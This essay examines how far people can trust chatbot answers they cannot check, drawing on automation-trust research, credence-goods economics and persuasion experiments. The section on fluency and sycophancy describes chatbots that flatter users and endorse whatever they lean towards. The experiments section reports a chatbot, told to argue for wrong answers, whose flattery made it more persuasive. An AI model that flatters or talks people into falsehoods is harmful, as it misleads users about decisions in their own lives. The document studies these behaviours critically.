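# Trusting chatbots when their answers cannot be checked

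## What calibrated trust is and what people ask chatbots

A chatbot is a conversational program built on a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text. People bring the same chatbot very different requests. One user pastes in a program that keeps crashing and asks for a fix, while another describes a relationship and asks whether to leave their partner. The first user can run the new code and know within a minute or so whether it still crashes. The second will see only the outcome of the choice they make, so they will quite possibly never find out whether the answer was any good.

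Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about how much this difference should matter. They disagree about whether people should rely on chatbots less for advice than for code, whether people actually do, and whether chatbots should give advice with warnings or only when a professional is involved. These questions all involve trust, and most of the vocabulary for discussing trust in machines comes from research that predates chatbots. That research studied automation, meaning autopilots, alarms and other equipment that does part of a person's job and sometimes gets it wrong.

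### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust in a chatbot is a person's willingness to accept and act on its answers without checking them. Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, use almost exactly this definition and distinguish trust from trustworthiness and reliance, which people easily confuse with it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Psychologists who study trust between people divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, of which ability is the easiest to test in a chatbot. Reliance is the act of using an answer, whatever the person says about trusting it. For example, someone can call chatbots unreliable and still paste an unread answer into a report.

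In practice, some people seem to rely on AI without trusting it. Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it. The survey only suggests this, because a person can use a chatbot every day without relying on it if they check everything it produces.

In the 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the machine can do, rather than as much trust as possible. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had already named the two ways people get this wrong. Misuse is relying on automation for things it cannot handle, and disuse is giving up on automation that would have helped. For single chatbot answers, these become overreliance, which is acting on wrong answers, and under-reliance, which is rejecting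 right ones. Yarza Navarro-Schär points out in *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* that patients can be harmed by following a bad recommendation or by dismissing a good one, and that people often start dismissing good ones after catching the system in a mistake.

Definitions of calibrated trust differ in a way that matters a good deal for advice. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, follow Lee and See and match trust to the system's actual capabilities and limitations. Jaidka and Cai match it to both the accuracy and the verifiability of the answers. If a chatbot gives excellent relationship advice that no user can ever confirm, a user who accepts all of it is well calibrated on Lee and See's definition but arguably too trusting on Jaidka and Cai's. Lee and See's definition is cleaner because it separates how good the answers are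 from whether anyone can tell. Calibrated trust, then, is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the kind of question asked.

The last few words of that definition matter because a chatbot can be more reliable on some subjects than on others. If it is right 95% of the time about spreadsheet formulas and 60% of the time about drug interactions, no single level of trust fits both. People do vary their trust, but not always according to how reliable the chatbot is on a subject. One of the 192 people who answered the online survey by Ryser and colleagues reported trusting ChatGPT fully when an error would not matter, and only 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. That is a sensible way to decide when to double-check, but an answer does not become less likely to be right because more depends on it. The respondent was mostly adjusting how much risk to take, and a person can get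 that right while badly misjudging how often the chatbot errs.

### A hundred answers

An invented example shows why one number is not enough to measure trust. A chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. User A accepts all 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, so A's overreliance is 75% and A's under-reliance is 0%. User B is warier and accepts 60 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. B's overreliance is 25% (5 of 20 wrong answers accepted), and B's under-reliance is also 25% (20 of 80 right answers rejected).

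A and B are equally far from the right overall level of trust. The chatbot is right 80 times, but A accepts 95 answers and B accepts 65, so A trusts it too much and B too little, each by 15 points. B is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. B accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, a gap of 50 percentage points, while A accepts 100% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, a gap of only 25 points.

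User C has heard that the chatbot is right 80% of the time and accepts 80 of its answers at random. On average, 64 of them are right and 16 are wrong. User D can test every answer and accepts the 80 that pass.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Under-reliance | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 15 | 75% | 0% | 95% |
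| B | 60 | 5 | 25% | 25% | 65% |
| C | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| D | 80 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

C and D accept the same number of answers. If a questionnaire asked what share of the chatbot's answers they trust, both would say 80%, which is perfectly calibrated. But C acts on more wrong answers than anyone else in the table, while D acts on none. A study that measures only the average level of trust, and not the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, can miss most of what matters to the user.

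Better sorting does not always leave a person better off, either. A makes 15 mistakes and B makes 25, counting the 20 good answers that B discards. If every mistake is equally harmful, A has the better habits. B avoids ten of A's wrong answers but passes up 20 right ones, so B comes out ahead only when acting on a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as passing up a right one. That is surely the case for doses of medicine but not for dinner suggestions.

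Measuring any of these rates requires a ground truth, an independent standard for marking answers right or wrong. A set of tests can serve as that standard for the crashing program, and a reference work can for the height of a mountain. For a medical question, physicians may have the standard when the person asking does not, so a researcher can measure overreliance that the user cannot notice. For the question about the partner, it is unclear what the standard would be. A researcher could ask a panel of counsellors, but would then be measuring only agreement with counsellors. The numbers on overreliance therefore come from questions whose answers somebody can mark, and applying them to other questions requires a further argument.

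### Fluency and sycophancy

A programmer can be in User D's position because they can run the code. A user who cannot test an answer still has to decide which answers to trust, and the most readily available evidence is the wording.

Fluency is the ease and polish of an answer's wording. Among people it is a rough sign of knowledge, since someone bluffing about tax law will often hesitate or become vague. The connection is much weaker in a language model. Developers train the model to produce likely continuations of text, and a false sentence can look as likely as a true one. They then train it further towards language that people find polite and balanced, whether or not it is true. Jaidka and Cai add that the standard tests reward a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty. As a result, wrong answers can sound as assured as right ones. An output that is plausible but factually incorrect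 is usually called a hallucination.

Fluent answers can be right, as 80 of the 100 were in the invented example. But all 100 could read equally well, so a user who judges them by their prose ends up in the same position as A or C. People also tend to judge answers this way. Jaidka and Cai point to older experiments in which readers judged statements truer when the font was easy to read, and aphorisms more accurate when they rhymed.

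Sycophancy makes another cue, agreement, unreliable. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the facts support. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives examples of what the company does not want from Claude, its chatbot: confirming that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user after hearing one side of the story, or telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow with no plan "sounds like the right call". A knowledgeable friend's agreement is informative because the friend might have disagreed. If a chatbot would endorse either leaving a partner or staying, depending on which the user leaned towards, its endorsement contains no information about the relationship. The programmer has some protection, because faulty code can still crash after a chatbot has praised it.

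### What people ask for

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and most of what they ask for is not code. The fullest figures come from OpenAI's classification of a million consumer messages a month. Using that data, Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical guidance was the largest category in September 2026, at 28.1% of messages. Writing made up 21.4%, images and other media 8.8%, and help with programming, mathematics and data analysis only 4.6%, down from 13.5% in July 2024. Looking things up accounted for about one message in five, according to Southern (2026) in *ChatGPT Data*. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the share of work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. The best figure for emotional matters is a year older. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues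 (2025) classified messages in much the same way in *How People Use ChatGPT*, and their co-author David Deming reported in the newsletter forklightning that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, compared with 4.2% about computer programming.

The coding share is too low to represent chatbots in general. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably understates technical use. Other products also attract different users. Coding was still the top use of Claude's website in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorted conversations by what they produced, and covered both ordinary chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product. Explanations were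 the most common output, at 17%, while guidance made up 11% and code and other technical work about a sixth. The drop between the two Claude figures is weak evidence that people want less help with code, because the figures measure slightly different things and programmers have been moving to a separate coding tool.

The emotional share, however, is easy to underrate. Deming put tutoring and teaching at 10.2% of ChatGPT messages, or more than 260 million a day. At that volume, the 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection came to nearly 50 million messages a day in mid-2025. The share is larger when counting people instead of messages. *Americans and AI* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice, and one in five of those under 30 did. It also found that 42% used chatbots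 to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 4% for companionship. These percentages include anyone who ever uses a chatbot for that purpose, so a person who once asked about a rash counts the same as a person who asks daily. That is a large part of why the survey and the message counts differ so much.

The share of Claude conversations that are personal rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under half at weekends. Anthropic says weekend use shifts from business correspondence and slide decks towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Requests for advice about sleep peak at around five in the morning. Doctors and financial advisers are not easy to reach for a second opinion at these times.

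These categories don't neatly separate answers a user can check from answers they can't. An answer is checkable here if the particular user can test it soon, and with less trouble than a wrong answer could cause. Practical guidance includes how-to advice, tutoring, creative ideas, and questions about health and fitness. Someone who asks how to stop a tap dripping will know by the evening whether the advice worked. Someone who asks for an exercise plan for a bad back may wait months and still not know whether the plan helped or the back got better on its own. A pupil who asks for an explanation of photosynthesis could check it against a textbook, but is asking because they don't yet know the subject. Even the 4.6% for programming, mathematics and data analysis is mixed, since a program that runs without crashing can still compute the wrong number.

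## Theory: why some answers cannot be checked and what that does to trust

A chatbot's answer can escape checking for five reasons, and the hardest questions usually involve several of them at once.

### Five reasons an answer escapes checking

Some answers cannot be checked because people don't agree on a standard for judging them. Two people can know all the same facts about a marriage and still disagree about whether it is worth saving, because they want different things from a marriage.

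In other cases there is a standard, but the outcome comes too late to act on. Someone who asks at 30 how much to pay into a pension will find out at 65 whether it was enough.

Even when the outcome of a choice is known quickly, it doesn't show what the other choice would have led to. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, an article on the economics of repair and diagnosis, gives the example of a garage that replaces brake shoes too early. The article points out that the new shoes work just as they would if the old ones had been faulty, so the driver can't tell from how the car brakes whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, someone who changes jobs on a chatbot's advice and is happy a year later can't tell whether they would have been happier staying.

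Users often lack the expertise to check an answer. A solicitor may see at a glance that a draft tenancy agreement is missing a clause, while the tenant who asked for the draft notices nothing wrong. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 Reddit accounts of using AI for legal problems and 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared the answers of several models, and some asked other Reddit users before acting. Others acted because the advice read like a lawyer's and reassured them. People who post about their legal problems on Reddit are probably more inclined than most to seek another opinion, so checking may be rarer elsewhere.

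Finally, the user may have given the model a one-sided account. A man who describes his wife's shouting, but not what he said just before it, may get advice that fits his account but not his marriage. An expert who read the whole conversation might find no fault with the advice, and the man is unlikely to notice the problem either. Leaving out the other side usually makes a story more consistent. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a review of when professionals' intuitions deserve trust, report that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is rather than how good it is.

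Every field that people bring to chatbots contains questions of both kinds:

| Field | A question the user can usually check | A question the user usually cannot check | Main obstacles to checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Does this function sort my list? (Run it.) | Is this login page secure? | Expertise; late outcome |
| Lookup | When does the museum open? (See its website.) | What caused the First World War? | No agreed standard; expertise |
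| Medical | What is the maximum dose of this painkiller? (Read the packet.) | Should I have the knee operation or wait? | Other choice unseen; late outcome; expertise |
| Legal | When is the deadline for my appeal? (Read the notice.) | Should I settle or go to court? | Other choice unseen; expertise; one-sided account |
| Financial | What are the monthly payments on this loan? (Use a calculator.) | Should I invest my savings or pay off the mortgage? | Late outcome; expertise |
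| Relationship | Would my partner mind a weekend with my parents? (Ask them.) | Should I leave my partner? | No agreed standard; other choice unseen; one-sided account |
| Emotional | Does this breathing exercise help me get to sleep? (Try it for a week.) | Was the end of the friendship my fault? | No agreed standard; one-sided account |

Where each example belongs in the table depends on the user. A security engineer could test the login page, while someone who can't run code couldn't test the sorting function. The financial row is unusual because the user can often find out how the rejected option turned out. Someone who paid off the mortgage, for example, can look up how shares performed. But one good decade for shares doesn't show that buying them was wise, since the same decision could easily have turned out badly.

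### Asymmetry of verification

Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this asymmetry of verification, and the standard example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* is a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as much work as computing it. Some answers are harder to check than to produce. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

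A chatbot is most useful to a careful person when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, since they save effort and can still check the answer. When checking takes as much work as producing the answer, they have to give up either the saved effort or the safety of checking. Mochen Yang, in *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), puts translation in this second group, because really verifying a translation means translating the passage again, which a user who doesn't read the language cannot do.

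The asymmetry also varies within a single answer. According to *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025), it is easy to find out whether code passes a particular test but hard to find out whether it does everything it was meant to do. Similarly, clicking on a link shows whether the page exists, which is Yang's example of an easy check, but the user has to read the page to learn whether it supports the claim.

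People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing for it. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a program. Writing these first is worth the effort when many people will attempt the same problem, but nobody can write an answer key for questions about one person's career.

Yang considers it circular to use a second chatbot as the checker, because if verifying is nearly as hard as solving, a model that might fail at one might equally fail at the other. That seems too strong as a general rule. Two models that make different mistakes will sometimes disagree, which at least alerts the user to a possible error. But agreement between models trained on similar text is weak evidence, and neither model can supply the wife's side of an argument if the user left it out.

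Wei is mainly interested in training, and he expects AI to improve fastest on tasks that are easy to verify. If he is right, the answers that users cannot check may also tend to be less reliable.

### Credence goods

Economists have studied a similar problem in ordinary markets. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality they discover in use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. Among a chatbot's answers, a link resembles a search good, a recipe resembles an experience good, and advice about a knee operation resembles a credence good.

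*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways a seller of credence goods can exploit a buyer. Undertreatment is providing a cheap service that fails to solve the problem, overtreatment is providing an expensive service when a cheap one would have worked, and overcharging is billing for work that was never done. Which one a dishonest seller chooses depends on what the buyer can observe. If a driver cannot see the work and pays only if the car runs, the garage profits most by making a small repair and billing for a large one. If the driver asks to see the replaced parts, the garage may profit more by replacing parts that were fine. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

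Buyers don't always respond by staying away. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports experiments with a market game in which half of consumers have a big problem and half a small one. Solving either is worth 10 points to the consumer, and walking away is worth 1.6. The cheap treatment solves only small problems. If experts are selfish and unrestrained, theory predicts that they will always provide the cheap treatment and that competition will push the price down to 3. A consumer who buys then gains 7 points half the time and loses 3 the other half, for an average of 2. That beats 1.6, so consumers keep buying even though they know that big problems will go unsolved. By the same logic, people could go on asking chatbots for advice because the alternative is worse, and heavy use would not be evidence that the advice is good.

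The remedy with the best experimental support is liability, which requires the seller to solve the buyer's problem. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 people play buyers and sellers under 16 combinations of rules. Liability made the market much more efficient, while letting buyers verify which service they had received or letting sellers build a reputation did little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers often still provided too little. The weak effect of reputation is discouraging because it is the safeguard people most often rely on with consumer products. Liability was simple to apply in the experiment because a problem was either solved or not, but a court would struggle to decide whether a chatbot had failed to solve someone's marriage problems.

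Unlike a mechanic, a chatbot has no repair to sell, and one on a flat subscription earns its developer nothing extra by recommending surgery. But as with mechanics, buyers reward the qualities they can see. A user can tell whether advice was quick, clear and kind, so a developer competing for users has a reason to improve those qualities whether or not the advice gets better. Sycophancy fits this prediction, although the market experiments did not test it.

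Erlei found that human consumers were less willing to approach language models acting as experts than human experts when the models were not liable for the outcome. This complicates the worry that people trust chatbots too readily, though these consumers knew that the expert could profit by cheating them, and someone asking a chatbot about a rash has no such warning. In another version, human experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. Efficiency rose a great deal, but only when consumers could see that objective. Knowing an adviser's objective can partly make up for being unable to check the advice.

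### When checking pays

Checking takes time or money, so it is not always worth doing. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of the check. Someone who never checks loses *pL* on average. Someone who checks pays *c* and still loses *L* whenever an error slips through, which comes to *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c*. The difference between the two is the average gain from checking:

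gain = *p* × *d* × *L* − *c*

In an invented example, a chatbot writes a short program with a 10% chance of a bug. The bug would cost £200, and £5 worth of testing would find it 90% of the time. The expected gain from testing is 0.1 × 0.9 × 200 − 5 = £13, so the test is worth running.

Now suppose the same chatbot recommends a career change, again with a 10% chance of being wrong, and that a wrong move would cost £20,000. A session with a careers adviser costs £200, but the adviser knows little more about the user's future than the chatbot does and would catch only one error in ten. The net gain from checking is 0.1 × 0.1 × 20,000 − 200 = £0, even though the stake is 100 times larger, because high stakes justify checking only when an effective check exists. If the adviser could catch half of the errors, the same session would bring a net gain of £800.

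These sums favour checking because they assume it never leads someone to reject a good answer. Suppose the careers adviser also talks people out of 5% of good moves, at a cost of £5,000 each. That subtracts another 0.9 × 0.05 × £5,000 = £225, and the session now leaves the user worse off on average.

The user also has to estimate *p*, and a user who trusts the chatbot too much will estimate it too low. A programmer who believes that only 2% of the chatbot's programs have bugs will calculate the gain from testing as 0.02 × 0.9 × 200 − 5, or −£1.40, and will stop testing even though it is worth £13. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models a similar problem in markets for experts. Buyers who trust an expert stop paying to verify the recommendations, which makes cheating profitable, and the risk of cheating then gives buyers a reason to verify again. In Kim's model some cheating always remains,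 because buyers would have no reason to check a perfectly honest expert.

Only the buyer's half of that cycle applies to chatbot errors, because a chatbot doesn't start making more mistakes when a user stops testing it. Kim's more surprising result, that buyers do better when verification has a moderate cost than when it is free, is similarly limited because it depends on an expert who cuts prices to make verification worthwhile for the buyer. Kim also treats AI as a cheap second opinion on human experts, so people can use a chatbot to check advice even though its own answers also need checking.

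### Learning with and without feedback

People could correct a bad estimate of *p* by finding out how earlier answers turned out. Suppose a user starts with the confidence of someone who has seen ten answers, eight of them right. Their estimate of the chatbot's reliability is 8/10, or 0.80. The next four answers are all wrong. If the user learns this, the record becomes 8 right out of 14 and the estimate falls to 0.57. If the user hears nothing, the estimate stays at 0.80. (This is the standard Bayesian calculation, with the ten imagined answers as the prior.)

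The second user has not reasoned badly. They received the same four wrong answers as the first user but no information about them, so they had no grounds for changing their mind. Many people would do worse and count an answer as right because it sounded right. Four such answers would raise the estimate to 12/14, or 0.86, after an unbroken run of errors. Experiments bear out the basic point: people learned to rely more on accurate chatbots than on inaccurate ones only when they received feedback, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

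Kahneman and Klein began with opposite views of human judgment. Kahneman had spent his career studying its errors, while Klein had studied the skills of firefighters and other experts. They agreed that intuition is reliable only when the situation contains valid cues and the person has had enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions, and some detected dangerous infections before blood tests did. Stock pickers lack valid cues, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have moved it.

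Someone who has used a chatbot for a year may feel that they have learned when to believe it. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, that feeling deserves some trust for spreadsheet formulas, where the user could see failures, but very little for advice about friends. Skill at judging one does not transfer to the other. Kahneman and Klein call professional skill "fractionated" because an auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud, and neither the auditor nor an observer can easily tell where the skill ends. The boundary is probably harder to see with a chatbot, which answers both kinds of question in the same window and tone.

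Feedback can also mislead. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they use what they learned. The environment is kind when the two match and wicked when they differ systematically. The paper's best-known example is a New York physician in the early 20th century who was famous for predicting typhoid. He examined patients' tongues by hand, and his predictions always came true because he was spreading the disease from one patient to the next.

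Relationship advice can work in the same way. If a chatbot wrongly tells a user that their partner is hiding something, the user may start searching the partner's phone, the partner may become guarded, and the advice will seem to have been right. Other errors come from missing feedback, since users see the results only of advice they followed, just as managers see the performance only of people who were hired. Hogarth and colleagues also describe the "hot stove" effect, in which one bad experience makes people avoid an option and so never learn that it was usually good. This effect could lead to under-reliance, for example if a user catches a chatbot in one legal error and never asks it about law again.

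### Questions with no correct answer

All this arithmetic assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers apply calibration to many decisions that are not simply right or wrong. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the path, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path as the shorter one. It is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the tool was well calibrated on the question of distance, but that did little to show whether taking the path was a good decision. Waiting, turning back or asking someone more experienced might all have been better.

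Benk and Sokol draw on a distinction between small worlds and large worlds. In a small-world decision, such as a bet on a die, the options and possible outcomes are known, and the probabilities are known or can be found out. In a large-world decision, some of these are unknown and may be unknowable. Calibration, they argue, needs three things that large worlds lack: a correct answer to compare with, a stable benchmark, and a fixed set of options and goals. The lack of a stable benchmark is a particular problem with chatbots. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may come away from the conversation caring more about freedom and less about salary, and will then judge the advice by priorities that the conversation changed.

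This objection applies to the career calculation above, which gives the advice a 10% chance of being wrong even though nobody could say exactly what would count as being wrong. Benk and Sokol argue that a better formal model, with explicit values for each outcome, would work only once somebody has settled what the options and goals are, which is often the hard part of the decision. They don't claim that trust is irrelevant or that calibration is useless for small-world problems. Their objection therefore applies strongly to a single reliability score for life advice but only weakly to one for drug doses.

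Benk and Sokol suggest judging the process by whether the chatbot asked what the user wanted, raised options they had not mentioned, and admitted what it could not know. A user can check these things without waiting years for an outcome. They also help with one-sided accounts, since a good adviser would ask what the other person might say. But Benk and Sokol concede that many people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision successful after a head injury. In practice, a chatbot can also produce the outward signs of a careful process as fluently as anything else, and noticing that it failed to ask an important question takes some of the expertise that the user lacks.

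Another reply is to check the factual parts. Advice about changing jobs may rest on a notice period, a salary range and a pension rule, all of which the user can look up. Cunningham suggests asking the model for a way to verify its answer, such as checking a legal memo's citations or testing a tax return against each rule. This is worth doing because the chance of an error grows with the number of facts. If an answer depends on five independent facts and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 77%. But even if every fact checks out, the advice can still be bad because the chatbot left out something relevant.

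Checking the parts of an answer can show that it is bad even when no single answer is best. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) counts a recommendation as good if it meets the buyer's firm requirements, gets the product facts right and makes a defensible trade-off among the buyer's preferences. A parent who needs six seats might do well with any of several cars, but a five-seat car would be a mistake. Much personal advice also has firm requirements, such as a budget or a medical condition. Overreliance still has a clear meaning when an answer violates them, so Benk and Sokol's objection applies mainly to the trade-off.

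For the trade-off, a researcher could ask whether the advice falls within the range of expert opinion. How much that reveals depends on how the experts formed their opinions. Kahneman and Klein accept agreement among peers as a mark of expertise only where there is evidence that it matches real success, as when colleagues can say that a fire would have spread less under a different captain. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and psychiatrists, and mixed results for physicians and nurses. They add that psychotherapists and finance professionals get "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on their long-term judgments, as do a chatbot's users. A panel of doctors is therefore a better standard for judging advice about a knee than a panel of stockbrokers is for advice about shares. Counsellors might well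 disagree about whether someone should leave a partner, so comparing a chatbot with a panel of them would catch only advice that none of them would give, such as telling someone to confront a violent partner alone.

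## Experiments on trust: feedback, fluency and repeated use

In theory, a user who never learns whether a chatbot's earlier answers were right cannot correct a mistaken level of trust. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people behave this way, and registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before analysing any data.

### A chatbot that was always wrong

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real one. The researchers chose questions that people find hard, and participants in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

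Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth) instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often it changed the participant's mind. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The rules forbade participants from consulting outside sources.

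The fifth question differed between experiments. In the first two it was one that the participant was very unsure about. In the third it was the right answer that the participant was surest of, so the adviser was always arguing for a wrong one. In the fourth it was an answer that the participant had given confidently, whether right or wrong. The last three columns show how often the adviser changed the participant's mind on this question, depending on its record on the first four:

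| Experiment and adviser | People | Feedback | Confidence beforehand | Always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot | 123 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chatbot | 128 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chatbot | 106 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: chatbot | 97 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | 103 | Yes | 95% | 25% | – | 6% |
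| 3: one-line hint | 114 | No | 95% | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: chatbot | 140 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another participant | 123 | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the chatbot measurably less persuasive. In the second experiment it was as persuasive as a chatbot that had been right four times, and the gap between 38% and 48% in the third could easily be due to chance. With feedback people did learn, but not as much as they should have. In the first experiment they rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet it still changed their minds 61% of the time. They were so unsure of their own answers that the researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance. Across that experiment, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

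In the third experiment, 67% of people who had seen the chatbot's perfect record confirmed gave up a right answer, of which they had been almost certain, because the chatbot argued against it. Only 38% did so when they had not seen the record confirmed. Feedback protected people from the bad adviser but made them more likely to follow the good one on the one occasion when it was wrong. It showed them how often the adviser was right but didn't teach them to recognise a wrong answer. A programmer whose chatbot has passed every test for a month could make the same mistake by no longer running the tests.

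People also trusted the chatbot from the start. In the fourth experiment, it changed people's minds in 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them, before it had a track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained.

Some participants without feedback noticed that something was wrong. In the second experiment, they rated the always-right adviser as having made fewer errors than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but this did not affect whose advice they took. Asking people whether they think a chatbot makes mistakes is therefore a poor way to find out whether they rely on it.

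### Hints, human advisers and flattery

For half of the participants, the third experiment replaced the conversation with a one-line hint, in which the assistant gave what it said was the correct answer without any reasons. On the fifth question, conversations changed people's minds 42% of the time and hints 17%. But a good record made both more persuasive by about the same amount. Participants may simply have learned whether the assistant's choice was a good or bad guide to the correct answer, without forming any kind of relationship with it.

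In the fourth experiment, some of the advisers were other participants who, like the chatbot, were told to argue for an assigned answer. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was a chatbot and 65% when it was a human. The human advisers had no special knowledge and had to argue against their own answer about half the time, so the result doesn't show how the chatbot would compare with a doctor or a teacher. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the chatbot, and they used mathematics in 13% of conversations, compared with 59% for the chatbot.

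The label "AI" probably had little effect on how persuasive the chatbot was. Participants with a human adviser could not tell whether it was a person or a machine, and they were about equally easy to persuade whichever they guessed (51% and 47%). The chatbot did, however, say more than the human advisers.

Confident people were harder to persuade, but mainly when they were right. Across the four experiments, the researchers estimated that a chatbot would change the mind of someone with a right answer 82% of the time if they were 50% confident and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. For someone with a wrong answer, the figures were 83% and 77%. People were therefore about as easy to move towards a falsehood as towards the truth when they were unsure, which is usually when they ask chatbots questions. Confidence was not a very good guide to being right either, as 45% of the answers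 that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, but those who said they enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder.

Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. If the chatbot's first message flattered the participant, the odds of changing their mind were about 2.5 times as high, after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. At that ratio, a 50% chance becomes about 71%. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the chatbot may have flattered people who already seemed willing to agree. Flattery also can't explain most of the persuasion, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive though it flattered in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

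### From physics questions to advice

The conditions without feedback most resemble asking for advice. If people behave as they did in these experiments, repeated bad advice will not by itself make them warier.

Every question in these experiments had a right answer. The results can therefore show that people fail to notice unreliability when nobody tells them about it, but not how often people accept bad advice about their own lives.

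The percentages might be higher or lower for personal questions. Jones and colleagues suspect that participants gave way partly because they had little emotional investment in the answers to factual questions. Participants also earned nothing extra for being right. A person deciding whether to resign has far more at stake and knows things about the job that the chatbot doesn't. But the adviser in the experiments had to talk people out of an answer, whereas a sycophantic chatbot only has to encourage what they already think.

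The adviser's errors were also deliberate. A chatbot meant to be accurate makes fewer errors than one instructed to argue for a falsehood, and it might express more doubt when it is wrong. Five short conversations in one sitting are a small sample of what a daily user experiences over a year.

### Longer answers and friendlier ones

People who get no feedback can still judge a chatbot's answers by their wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people can learn from it. Each of 301 American adults saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Some questions were trivia and others came from exams in specialist subjects.

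The test of whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones was how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 59% to 60% for participants who read the models' ordinary explanations, and 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities, which users never see. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the models' useful information about which answers were doubtful.

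Participants also overestimated how often the models were right about the exam questions. This finding is weaker than it looks because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of them right. Someone who reasonably expected the models to perform as well as usual would therefore have overestimated their accuracy. Participants' poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones does not depend on this choice of questions in the same way.

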